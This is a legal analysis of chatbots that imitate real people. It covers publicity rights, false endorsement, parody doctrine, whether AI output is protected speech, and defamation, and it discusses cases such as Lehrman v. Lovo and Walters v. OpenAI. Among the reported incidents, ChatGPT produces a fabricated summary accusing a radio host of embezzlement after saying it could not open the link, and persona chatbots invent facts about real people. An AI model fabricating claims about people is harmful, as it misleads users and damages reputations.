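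Nilay Patel, an editor whose name the tool had also used, interviewed Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, for The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*. Mehrotra apologised for the feature but said the legal claims were "without merit". He argued that people who publish work online want credit when others use it, and that nobody can give credit without a name. Each suggestion named and linked to a specific published work, and notices at the top and bottom of the panel said that the experts had no relationship with the company. He called this attribution and thought it was far from impersonation. He added that hardly anyone had used the feature.

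Patel replied that the lawsuit concerns the commercial use of names, not impersonation. A notice that King has no connection with Grammarly is not written consent from King. The attribution argument would be stronger if the suggestions had come from the works cited, as when a textbook credits an author for a rule she published. But Mehrotra conceded that it is very hard to work out from finished articles how their author would edit someone else's draft, and Patel said he had never given advice like the advice under his name. Low usage may reduce the damages, but it has no bearing on whether the suggestions came from the cited works.

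Casey Newton notes that anyone can paste a draft into an ordinary chatbot and have it edited in his style, without his permission or any payment to him. He thinks Grammarly behaved worse because it sold this ability as a feature under real people's names. The commercial view supports that distinction. When a user types the name, the model company is selling a general tool, whereas Grammarly chose to show the names to customers. The difference shrinks if a chatbot company starts to advertise the famous people its model can imitate.

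Superhuman first offered to remove experts who sent an email. Then, on the day Angwin sued, it announced that it would disable the feature. Mehrotra says the announcement came before the lawsuit. The company now offers experts who build their own agents 70 percent of the revenue, which suggests that their participation has a price. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no ruling in the case, which is before Judge John Koeltl.

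Expert Review gave advice in short comments, not first-person conversations. A chatbot that told subscribers "I would cut this paragraph" in Angwin's name would be harder to defend as attribution.

### Two voice actors and a subscription service

The same New York court has already let a similar claim proceed over cloned voices. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings to anonymous buyers through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. One buyer told Lehrman his recordings were for "research purposes only", and the other told Sage hers were test scripts for internal use. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. They later heard Lehrman's voice, or something very like it, narrating a podcast. According to their complaint, the buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration by subscription, and Lovo was offering clones of the two actors as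 "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, allowed the actors' claims under sections 50 and 51 to go forward, along with claims for breach of contract and under state consumer-protection law. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he assumed that their allegations were true, and the actors could still lose at trial. Copyright helped them much less. As Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains, the judge held that copyright protects a recording against copying but not against new recordings that imitate the voice.

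Lovo's customers did not know who Kyle Snow was, and most had never heard of Lehrman. They paid for a pleasant, usable voice. Lehrman's loss therefore has little to do with fame and resembles that of a worker whose employer has copied his labour. An unknown editor could make a similar complaint if a writing coach drew on the editor's comments under an invented name, but New York's statute would help the editor less because it protects voices and does not mention ways of editing.

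### False endorsement and passing off

A person can also sue over false endorsement, a misleading suggestion that she supports a product or service. In the United States, the usual basis is section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. The claimant must show that her identity works like a trademark, showing customers who backs a product, and that the defendant's use is likely to confuse them. Woody Allen won such a case in 1985 against a video-rental chain that had put a lookalike in its advertisements.

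A plaintiff claiming false endorsement need not be a celebrity, but customers must know her well enough to infer an endorsement. Judge Oetken accepted that a voice can support such a claim, but he dismissed the actors' Lanham Act claims because Lovo was selling their voices as the product itself. He relied on a case about a baseball calendar containing photographs of Babe Ruth. The photographs showed buyers what was in the calendar and did not suggest that Ruth's family had approved it. Oetken also worried that if Lehrman's voice were a trademark, Lehrman might be able to sue a newcomer for working with a voice that happened to sound like his.

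This reasoning could leave a large gap in protection for people simulated by chatbots. A persona of an actress is arguably the content of the product, as Ruth was in the calendar. Her claim would be stronger if the app used her name in its advertisements, because customers might well assume that she had agreed. A prominent notice that she had not agreed would weaken this claim, but it would not defeat a right-of-publicity claim.

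English law offers narrower protection because it has no general image right. A claimant usually relies on passing off, an old rule against misrepresenting one trader's goods as another's. She must prove that she has goodwill (the power of her name to attract customers), that the defendant misled a substantial number of people, and that this damaged her. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won in 2002 after a radio station altered a photograph to show him holding a radio with the station's name on it. The singer Rihanna won against Topshop in 2013 over a T-shirt bearing her picture. The judge said that selling her image was not in itself unlawful, but found that the shop's earlier links with her and the choice of photograph would lead some fans to think she had approved the shirt.

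A 1998 case is closer to a persona chatbot. The *Evening Standard*, a London newspaper, ran a spoof diary written in the first person as Alan Clark, a Conservative member of parliament who was famous for his real diaries. Clark's name and photograph appeared at the top, and an introduction explained that the journalist Peter Bradshaw was imagining what Clark might write. The judge found that the heading had misled a substantial number of readers despite the introduction, and Clark won. The ruling still allowed people to parody him, and the newspaper could have continued with a clearer heading. Clark's sales of his own diaries also gave him commercial goodwill to protect, which an MP who had never published anything would have struggled to show.

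Treating identity as an asset can also harm its owner, who can sell it and lose control of it. Oetken cites a dispute in which the explorer Jacques Cousteau had transferred his rights to a society, which then stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. In another, a court ordered a social-media influencer to hand over her accounts to a company that had bought trademark rights in her name, though an appeal court partly overturned the order. An actress who sells the rights to her persona at 22 could find at 40 that a company she dislikes owns them. Someone who sees identity as a matter of dignity would say she should never have been able to sell so much of it.

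### Free chatbots and private people

Much use of persona chatbots is free. For example, a fan creates a chatbot of a footballer, thousands of strangers talk to it, and the platform shows them advertisements. The platform earns more the longer these users stay, but the fan earns nothing.

Under American law, using someone's identity near an advertisement is not always a commercial use. A New York newspaper may print a politician's name to sell more copies, because courts ask whether the article is newsworthy and disregard the wish for profit. Under California's statute, a use does not require consent "solely because" the material contains paid advertising; the test is how directly the use is connected with the advertising. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), a country rapper sued over pages that users had made to criticise him, pointing out that Facebook ran advertisements beside them. A California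 appeal court held that Facebook had not used his identity by letting unrelated advertisements appear next to other people's pages.

A chatbot platform could rely on that case, but its position is weaker than Facebook's. Users wrote the pages about the rapper, whereas the platform's own software writes what the footballer persona says. The software may also recommend the persona to new users, as the Chinese bookkeeping app did. California's courts have described the required advantage as one gained "commercially or otherwise", which could cover attracting an audience. Under the commercial view, a persona should probably count as commercial when the platform promotes it or uses it to sell advertising, but not when it goes unnoticed among millions of others. This distinction will be hard to apply because only the platform has the relevant figures.

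Private people pose a more serious difficulty for the commercial view. Suppose a man turns a colleague's messages into a chatbot and asks it for advice about his marriage. Nobody would pay to talk to her, she has no endorsement deals to lose, and he is not selling anything. The commercial view therefore gives almost no grounds for objecting, even if he makes the copy flirt with him.

US law gives private people more protection than the theory implies. New York passed its statute in 1903, after a flour company had put a teenager's portrait on 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. She was not famous, and the state's highest court had ruled that she had no legal right to privacy. California sets minimum damages of $750, which helps people who cannot prove a larger loss. Ordinary people's identities can also have commercial value. When Facebook turned users' "likes" into advertisements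 shown to their friends, a judge accepted in 2011 that a friend's recommendation has a market value. Facebook later settled for $20 million.

Unlike the colleague, all these people could point to a company that was advertising or selling something. Protection also varies by state. In an essay quoted by FlowingData, Angwin notes that some states protect only celebrities or cover only advertising. She wants a federal right, and criticises the proposed NO FAKES Act as too narrow. The act would restrict realistic digital copies of people.

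The New York and California statutes are better understood as a mixture of two views. They apply only to commercial uses, which fits the view that identity is an asset, but they also protect people whose identities have almost no market value, which fits the view that simulation requires consent. Angwin's complaint combines the two. She seeks money that the experts might have earned, which a licence fee would provide, but she also objects that Grammarly attributed to them "words" they "never uttered", which a fee would not resolve.

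### Verdicts on the four test cases

Case B, the writing coach, is the clearest wrong on this view. Subscribers are paying for the author's name and manner, and she receives nothing. The company could fix this by agreeing a fee with her. It could also remove her name, which would probably end a claim in New York, though not necessarily in California if the advertising still made it obvious who she was.

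The actress in Case C has a strong claim if the app charges users or sells advertising. Her voice is part of how she earns a living, and the app's maker copied it deliberately, much as Ford's agency copied Midler's. But on this view, her loss is what she would have charged for the work, even though she might have refused to play a stranger's girlfriend at any price. The view also implies that there would be little wrong with the same companion if a hobbyist gave it away. That bad result is the best reason not to rely on this view alone.

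On this view, the comedian in Case A owes the head of government nothing, because the chatbot is free, the label prevents any suggestion of endorsement, and politicians don't normally earn a living by licensing their identities. If the platform sold subscriptions by advertising the chatbot, the view might require it to pay the politician for being mocked. US courts would probably avoid that result through exceptions for satire or for uses that transform a person's identity into something new.

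This view also permits Case D, since the civic group sells nothing and the candidate has no market for her answers to voters. It would equally permit the group's chatbot to promise that she will reopen the factory. If the promise were false, she could lose the election because of it, but she would not lose licensing income.

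## The view that imitation is protected speech

A third view is that people have no right to block imitations of themselves or to be paid for them. Its supporters argue that speaking as someone is one way of speaking about them, and that nobody should need a politician's permission to speak about that politician.

Writers imitated living people long before chatbots did. While Margaret Thatcher was prime minister, the British magazine *Private Eye* ran spoof letters in the voice of her husband, Denis. In Curtis Sittenfeld's mostly serious novel *Rodham* (2020), Hillary Rodham narrates a life in which she never marries Bill Clinton. Both the letters and the novel attribute invented words to a living person at great length.

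Defenders of this view worry most that a consent rule would let powerful people veto imitations of themselves. Around 1870, the cartoonist Thomas Nast drew many cartoons attacking William "Boss" Tweed, whose associates were robbing New York City. Under such a rule, Tweed could have stopped the cartoons by refusing consent, without proving that anything in them was false.

This argument is strong when the person imitated is powerful, but it barely applies to a man who turns his colleague's messages into a chatbot, because nobody needs to simulate her to hold her to account. A defender could reply that the state should stay out of private fantasies, but that argument has nothing to do with political debate, and it fails once the man shows the chatbot to coworkers.

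### A parody nobody believed

The leading American case concerns a fake interview published in November 1983 by the pornographic magazine *Hustler*. It parodied a Campari advertising campaign in which celebrities described their "first time" drinking the liqueur. In the parody, Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody - not to be taken seriously". When Falwell sued, the jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the interview as fact, but it awarded him $100,000, plus punitive damages, for emotional distress.

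In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech and also limits the damages that courts may award over speech. A public figure who sues over the distress caused by a parody must show that it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Falwell argued that the interview was too outrageous to count as political caricature. Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that it compared poorly with Nast's cartoons, but he thought jurors would judge outrageousness by their own tastes.

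The Falwell interview has much in common with a persona chatbot. *Hustler* attributed invented words to a living man, without his permission, in a magazine it sold for profit. But the magazine won because no reader could believe the words. A chatbot that gives plausible answers about tax policy in a government minister's name would have a much weaker defence. The rule also covers only public figures and officials.

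The ruling also leaves the right of publicity largely untouched. The justices noted that the actual malice rule does not apply to that right, and cited their 1977 decision about Hugo Zacchini, who performed as a human cannonball. A television station had filmed and broadcast his entire act without his consent, and the First Amendment did not protect the station from his claim.

### How much the imitation adds

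California's courts developed a test for balancing free speech against the right of publicity. The artist Gary Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges without a licence from the company that owned the dead comedians' rights. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), the California Supreme Court accepted that the drawing was speech, even on a T-shirt and even when sold for profit. It still made him pay his $75,000 profit and $150,000 in legal fees, because the drawing added too little to the Stooges' faces.

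Under this test, a work is protected if it transforms the celebrity's likeness into the artist's own expression. The likeness can be one of the raw materials but not "the very sum and substance of the work". Judges ask whether imitation or creation predominates and ignore artistic quality, so they may protect a crude joke but not a skilful portrait. If the work sells mainly for reasons other than the celebrity's fame, they usually presume it is protected. The court also said that the right of publicity is an economic right and does not let celebrities censor portrayals they dislike.

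The judges approved an earlier decision that protected trading cards mocking baseball players. They also discussed a ruling against an Elvis Presley impersonator whose show did little more than faithfully copy Presley's act. In *Winter v. DC Comics*, the California Supreme Court ruled for the comic-book publisher, which had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villains who were half human and half worm.

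Video games are a closer comparison for chatbots. In 2013 Electronic Arts lost in two federal appeals courts over games that reproduced college football players down to their build and shirt number. It lost even though users could alter the players and every match was new, because the games showed the athletes doing what they were known for. A company that sells a simulated novelist could argue that each reply is new, but the same reasoning could apply, since the chatbot would be shown writing, which is what the novelist is known for.

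Dramas have fared better in court. In 2018 a California appeal court threw out Olivia de Havilland's claim against a television series in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. The writers had invented an interview and attributed words to her that she never said, but the portrayal was part of a larger story about Hollywood.

The test therefore gives the least protection to the most faithful imitation. The personas that contradicted the real person least in the interview tests by Li and colleagues would probably have the weakest claim to be transformative, while a chatbot that turned the same person into a pompous wizard would have a stronger one. This is partly reasonable, because a faithful copy can take the original's customers and a parody rarely does. It makes less sense for politicians, because a faithful imitation of a politician may be the most informative kind. The California judges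 allowed for this by counting factual reporting among the creative contributions that deserve protection.

### Parody in copyright and trademark law

Lawyers defending a chatbot may also cite well-known parody cases about songs, drawings and brands. These cases help define parody, but they concern defences to copyright and trademark claims and don't establish how a court should rule when a person objects to being imitated.

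In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the US Supreme Court (1994) considered a version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" by the rap group 2 Live Crew. The group had offered to pay for permission, but the publisher refused. The group released the song anyway and sold nearly 250,000 copies. An appeal court treated the song's commercial purpose as almost decisive against the group. The Supreme Court disagreed, because most criticism and news reporting also makes money, and sent the case back for a fuller assessment.

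Justice David Souter distinguished parody from satire. A parodist has to borrow from a work to comment on it, whereas a satirist who uses the work to mock something else needs another reason for borrowing. The distinction also helps with chatbot personas of real people, although no rule requires courts to apply it there. A comedian has to imitate a prime minister to mock the prime minister's evasions, but could mock dating apps without using an actress's voice.

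European copyright law allows a parody to target something other than the work it copies. At a New Year's reception in Ghent in 2011, Johan Deckmyn, a member of the far-right party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars whose cover imitated a 1961 comic book. The original showed a character in a white tunic throwing coins to a crowd. Deckmyn's version put the mayor of Ghent in the tunic and replaced the crowd with people of colour and people wearing veils. The comic artist's heirs sued for copyright infringement.

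In *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. It need not criticise that work. But national courts must also strike a fair balance between the copyright owner's interests and the parodist's freedom of expression. The case concerned a drawing of the mayor of Ghent that imitated a comic book cover. If the drawing carried a racist message, the comic book author's heirs had a legitimate interest in not having the book associated with it. The mayor was not a party, so the judgment does not decide whether he could have objected as the living person depicted.

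Trademark law matters when a company sells a chatbot under somebody's name. American film-makers and musicians often rely on a test from a suit by the actress Ginger Rogers over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*. The test allows an artistic work to use a name that is relevant to its content, as long as it does not explicitly mislead people about its source or content. The US Supreme Court limited this protection in *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023). VIP sold a dog toy called Bad Spaniels, shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle. The justices held that because VIP was using the joke as its own brand, the ordinary test of whether customers would be confused applied.

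A trial judge has since found that VIP's toy was unlikely to cause confusion but banned it for damaging the whiskey's reputation (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An appeal court reversed the finding of damage on 4 August 2026. The appeal judges faulted the distiller's expert for ignoring the effect of an obvious joke (*It's Hard for Parodic Products to Tarnish Famous Trademarks*, Eric Goldman's blog). A comedian who named an app after a senator might therefore lose the special protection for artistic works and still win, because few people would think the senator had made it.

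### Satire and novels in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and the European Court of Human Rights has used it to defend crude satire. In 2007 it ruled for an Austrian artists' association that had exhibited a painting of public figures, including a politician, in sexual positions. In 2013 it ruled for a Frenchman who had waved a placard at President Nicolas Sarkozy bearing an insult that Sarkozy himself had used. The court regards exaggeration as part of satire and examines attempts to punish satire with particular care, but it weighs each case and allows some restrictions.

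That weighing can produce results an American court would reject. In June 1987, eight months before the Falwell decision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the conviction of a cartoonist who had drawn Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, as a copulating pig. The judges thought the drawings attacked Strauss's dignity as a human being.

German courts have also restricted serious fiction. Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* follows an actor who makes his career under the Nazis, whom many readers recognised as Gustaf Gründgens, Mann's former brother-in-law. After Gründgens died, his adopted son obtained a ban on the book. The Constitutional Court split evenly in 1971, so the ban stood. A publisher released the book despite the ban ten years later.

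The same court revised its approach in 2007, in a case about Maxim Biller's novel *Esra*. Biller's former girlfriend and her mother had recognised themselves in it. The judges presumed that a novel is fiction, even if readers can identify the models for its characters. But they held that the more closely a character resembles a real person, and the more private the matters described, the more the author must fictionalise. The former girlfriend won because the book described her sex life in recognisable detail. The court found that the ban had gone too far in the mother's case and sent her claim back.

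The judges in the Biller case would readily rule against a chatbot built from a colleague's messages and offered to the public as a lover, because it would closely resemble her and concern the most private part of her life. They would be more likely to allow a chatbot of a finance minister discussing budgets. The presumption of fiction might not help either developer much, though, because readers know that a novel is fiction, while many chatbots present their answers as information.

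### Whether an interactive chatbot can be parody

*Hustler*'s editors chose every word of the Falwell interview, and the jury could read all of it. In Case A, the parody of a head of government, the comedian writes only the instructions for a model that generates the jokes, and he may never see most of them. A court can't examine the complete work either, because the chatbot will keep producing new conversations.

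A satirical chatbot can also stop being satirical partway through a conversation. It might open by announcing a ministry for the Prime Minister's hair. Forty messages later, a user asks whether to put off claiming a pension, and the model, which has also been trained to be helpful, gives a sensible answer in the Prime Minister's name. That reply contains no mockery, so it would fail the definition in *Deckmyn*. It is also believable, so the reasoning in Falwell's case no longer applies. Another user might get the same persona to take part in a sexual scene, which the comedian never intended and would not have written.

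But no rule requires a satirist to plan each line. A performer who plays a politician on stage and takes questions from the audience doesn't know what she will say next, and people still call her act satire. Her skill lies in the character, which determines how she will dodge a new question. The comedian makes similar choices when he decides what the chatbot boasts about and which questions it avoids.

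The comparison with a stage performer works only up to a point, because she hears herself and can stop, whereas the comedian writes the chatbot's instructions and isn't there when it talks to users. He can still test it with hostile and sincere questions, and instruct it to answer a request for advice with another joke or drop the role. If he does this and a determined user breaks the character anyway, it seems fair to judge the chatbot mainly by its design, since a user who spends an hour steering a parody into erotica has written much of the result.

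A chatbot can be parody, but labeling it "parody" isn't enough. A court could look at its instructions and a fair sample of ordinary conversations to judge whether a typical user would repeatedly encounter mockery. A persona that jokes in its greeting but is otherwise a pleasant companion would not qualify as parody.

### Whether chatbot output is speech at all

All this depends on the chatbot's output being speech. The best-known American ruling on this question came in a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The chatbot played a fictional character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

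In May 2025 Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video-game characters and social media, which both receive protection, but had not explained why words put together by a language model express anything.

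Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 case about content moderation. Barrett observed that an algorithm written to remove posts taking a particular position carries out a human choice. If a platform's owners instruct an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and leave the definition to the model, it is less clear that any human has chosen the message. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second arrangement. By the same reasoning, Case A should have a stronger claim to protection than a general companion app, because a person decided that the politician should boast and dodge.

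The ruling was preliminary, as Eric Goldman's blog stresses in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, and it quickly drew criticism. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, called the result unfortunate. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that early decisions about a new medium tend to shape later ones, and that uncertainty in the meantime discourages people from speaking.

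The parties settled the suit before a higher court resolved the question, and by July 2026 courts had given no definitive guidance, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*. Character.AI is now bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, so another company will probably have to argue the point. That company may be OpenAI, which faces a suit by a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

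Legal scholars disagree about where a speech right would come from. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson traced it to people, including those who build the model and those who read its output. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), answered that the companies neither intend nor can predict the particular sentences their models produce. The Columbia Journalism Review column adds that a model strings words together without meaning to communicate anything.

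That objection is weaker for a persona than for a general assistant, because whoever created the character usually meant to communicate something. It also leaves out the audience. If a government banned every chatbot that mocked the president, people who wanted to hear the mockery would lose something, regardless of what happens inside the model. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating output as speech is clearly better than letting officials decide what AI may say. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which often criticises technology companies, also fears official control over viewpoints. But at a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) recorded in September, she said that only some of what developers do is expressive.

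A California ruling from August 2026 shows how a court might draw that line. The judge refused to block a state law on addictive social-media feeds for minors, calling a personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's interests, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the decision for protecting a platform's choice to remove posts but not its choice to recommend them. A companion chatbot that learns to say whatever keeps a user talking looks rather like a mirror, unlike a parody that insults every user in the same way. Chatbot makers have a somewhat better argument for protection than platforms do, because a chatbot produces the words, whereas a feed only arranges other people's posts.

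Companies that claim this protection may not want the responsibility that comes with it. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, point out that xAI told a federal court in Colorado that Grok's outputs are protected speech. Yet when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update. If the words are the company's speech, the company should answer for them as a newspaper would. Even if courts fully accepted the claim, many legal limits would remain, including those on libel and false advertising, which are also speech.

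### How the test cases come out

Case A is the kind of speech this view is meant to protect. The politician governs a country, the jokes are about governing, and no reasonable user would believe them. The politician's dislike of the chatbot is no reason to remove it. The comedian's position weakens only if the chatbot regularly gives sincere advice in the politician's persona.

Under the strict view, the company in Case B, the writing coach, could imitate the author, because criticism of a draft is speech and nobody owns her style. American courts would probably disagree, because the coach does not comment on the author, its appeal comes largely from her fame, and the company uses her name as a brand. An unauthorised guide to her methods, written in the third person, would be much safer, and readers would lose little.

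Case C, the flirtatious companion with an actress's voice, shows why few people should accept the view without limits. The developer uses her voice because users like it, not to comment on her. That is close to the borrowing "to get attention" that Souter distrusted in *Campbell*, and a German court would place the companion at the most private end of the scale in *Esra*. A defender can say that erotic fiction is still fiction and that everyone using the app knows it, but the law can protect satire of the powerful without protecting this use of her voice.

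Case D, the voter-information chatbot, has a strong claim to protection because it concerns a candidate's record during a campaign. The strict view also protects its guess about the factory, since journalists routinely predict what politicians will do. But a journalist would write that the candidate will probably fight to reopen the factory. The chatbot's first-person promise leaves out the "probably", and a voter could easily believe it.

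## The view that only falsehood should be punished

Some people think the law should punish simulations of real people only when they spread damaging lies. A voter who believes the chatbot's promise about the factory, for example, now believes something false about the candidate. People who hold this view would otherwise let anyone simulate anyone. They point out that courts have punished damaging lies for centuries, and they think a new right over identity would mostly help people suppress accurate or harmless imitations.

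This position avoids some of the worst results of its rivals. A politician can't use it to veto satire, because he has to show that a statement was false. It also protects people who aren't famous. If a chatbot of an office worker falsely tells her colleagues that she stole from the till, she may have a claim even though nobody would pay to use her name. And it permits a faithful chatbot of a minister, whereas California's test for transformative works gives faithful imitations the least protection.

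### What a claimant has to prove

The main law behind this view is defamation. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware ruling on false statements by Google's chatbots, lists what a claimant must show. The statement must be damaging to reputation and refer to the claimant. The defendant must have published it to a third party who understood its damaging meaning, and the claimant must have suffered injury. American claimants usually must also prove that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault.

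Many of a persona's mistakes do no harm to anyone's reputation. In October 2025 the conservative commentator Matt Walsh talked on his podcast to a chatbot designed to mimic him. *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation* (Clements, 2025) reports that the chatbot claimed to have a 17-year-old stepdaughter named Sofia. When Walsh corrected it, it told him to name his six children. The claim about a stepdaughter was false but hardly shameful. The chatbot also supported same-sex marriage, which Walsh opposes. Most people wouldn't think less of him for that, but his audience might, and American courts often accept damage to a person's standing within a substantial and respectable group as reputational harm.

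In this area of law, publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than its subject. What the chatbot told Walsh therefore doesn't count as publication, and Walsh broadcast the conversation himself. He would need to find another user who had heard something similar from the chatbot.

A chatbot that uses a person's name nearly always refers to that person, but it may attach someone else's history to the name. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) describes a suit by Jeffery Battle, a technologist whom Microsoft's Bing had confused with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. A retrieval persona could make the same mistake in the first person if its archive mixed two people's records. The court sent the suit to private arbitration at Microsoft's request, so there was no public ruling on defamation.

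Labels mainly affect how the listener understands the words. Under Delaware law, the test is whether a third party would see the statement as defamatory, and the plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone believed it. But the claim fails if no reasonable person would take the words as fact, as with *Hustler*'s fake interview with Jerry Falwell.

Fault is the hardest element to apply to a chatbot. A private claimant usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and Adams notes that a company has actual malice only if the people responsible for the publication had it. Usually nobody at a chatbot company reads a statement before the user does, so nobody there knows it is false. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, asks whether the standard means anything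 when a machine produced the words.

### When invented words are a false statement of fact

A persona can make a false claim about a real person's life, or it can attribute to them an opinion they never expressed. "I was convicted of fraud" is false if the person was never convicted. If a persona of a senator says "I despise the people who vote for me," the claim is harder to verify because nobody can look up what she secretly feels. But people can check whether she said it, and a false report that she did could ruin her.

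The leading American case on invented quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991. The journalist Janet Malcolm had recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Her article quoted him as saying that two senior colleagues had treated him "like an intellectual gigolo", whose company they enjoyed in private but not in public. On the tape, he had said they found him "much too junior" to be seen with. Masson said Malcolm had made up this and other quotations, and sued for libel.

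The court explained that a made-up quotation can damage a reputation in two ways. It can contain a false fact, such as a politician's confession to a crime he did not commit. Or having said it can reflect badly on the supposed speaker, whether or not the content is true. Malcolm's article quoted Masson as predicting that colleagues would call him the greatest analyst who ever lived, after Freud. The boast made him look ridiculous however good an analyst he was. The court added that people readily believe damaging words attributed to the person they damage, because few people run themselves down without reason. A commentary also titled *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (1991) quotes a New York court that in 1929 had already described libel by "putting in her mouth" damaging words.

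Masson wanted any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar to count as a knowing falsehood. The court refused, since reporters working from notes often have to reconstruct what people said. But it also rejected the lower court's rule, which had protected a quotation as long as it was a rational interpretation of the speaker's real words. It held instead that a deliberate change counts as a knowing falsehood if it causes "a material change in the meaning". The case continued, and Masson eventually lost. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found that some quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless enough for libel.

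The justices also recognised that quotation marks do not always signal a real quotation. In an earlier California case, a television reviewer printed an imaginary conversation between two people, and the court decided that no reasonable reader would think it had taken place. A notice that a work is historical fiction can also make clear that its quotations are not real. An invented quotation is therefore a false statement of fact if a reasonable reader would believe the person said it, and the person said nothing with materially the same meaning. The claimant must still prove harm and fault to win.

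Under this rule, a clear label should usually defeat a claim about words alone. A user who knows that a program is imitating the senator will not think she has said she despises her voters. If the label is missing, the developer can't defend the line as a fair extrapolation from her speeches, because the court in Masson's case denied protection even to loose interpretations of words someone had actually spoken.

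A label saying that a chatbot is a simulation does less to excuse false statements of fact. Suppose a labelled chatbot of a mayor, advertised as built from his public record, tells a user, "I repaid the loan only after the newspapers found out." The user knows that the mayor did not write this, but may well assume that the loan is in the record. In Masson's case the court cited an earlier ruling that a statement of opinion can imply a fact, and the same reasoning could easily cover a simulated answer.

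### The radio host, the activist and the solar company

The main American defamation suits over chatbots concern third-person statements about the claimant, not chatbots speaking as the claimant, but they still show how judges might handle a persona.

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. Then he gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access, but after Riehl tried several more times it produced a summary anyway. According to this summary, the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the suit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

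Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, for reasons set out in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had shown him warnings that it could not open the link and had a knowledge cutoff date. OpenAI's terms of use also included a warning about errors and, as AEI notes, an instruction to check the output. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fabricated answers, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that this summary was fabricated too.

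Cason would have ruled for OpenAI even if Riehl had believed the story. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful AI company would have done differently, and he did not challenge an expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued that releasing a model known to make things up was negligent. Cason answered that this would make a company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Since Walters could not show negligence, he could not meet the higher standard that applied to him as a public figure. He had also admitted that the summary did him no harm. Clements reports that Walters did not appeal because he could not afford a long legal fight.

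Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, future suits of this kind will fail. But Cason's decision is one trial court's ruling on unusually weak facts. Lambert lists questions it leaves open, including what happens when a false statement reaches many people, when the reader believes it, or when the company has already received a complaint.

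A persona's label is stronger than OpenAI's warnings in one respect, since it states that the speaker is not real. But much of Riehl's suspicion came from ChatGPT's contradictions and its statements about its own limits. Developers of persona chatbots try to remove that sort of behaviour because it breaks the illusion.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has brought two suits. In April 2025 he sued Meta over its chatbot's statement that he took part in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. They settled in August, before any court ruled on whether Meta was liable, and Starbuck later advised Meta about AI bias.

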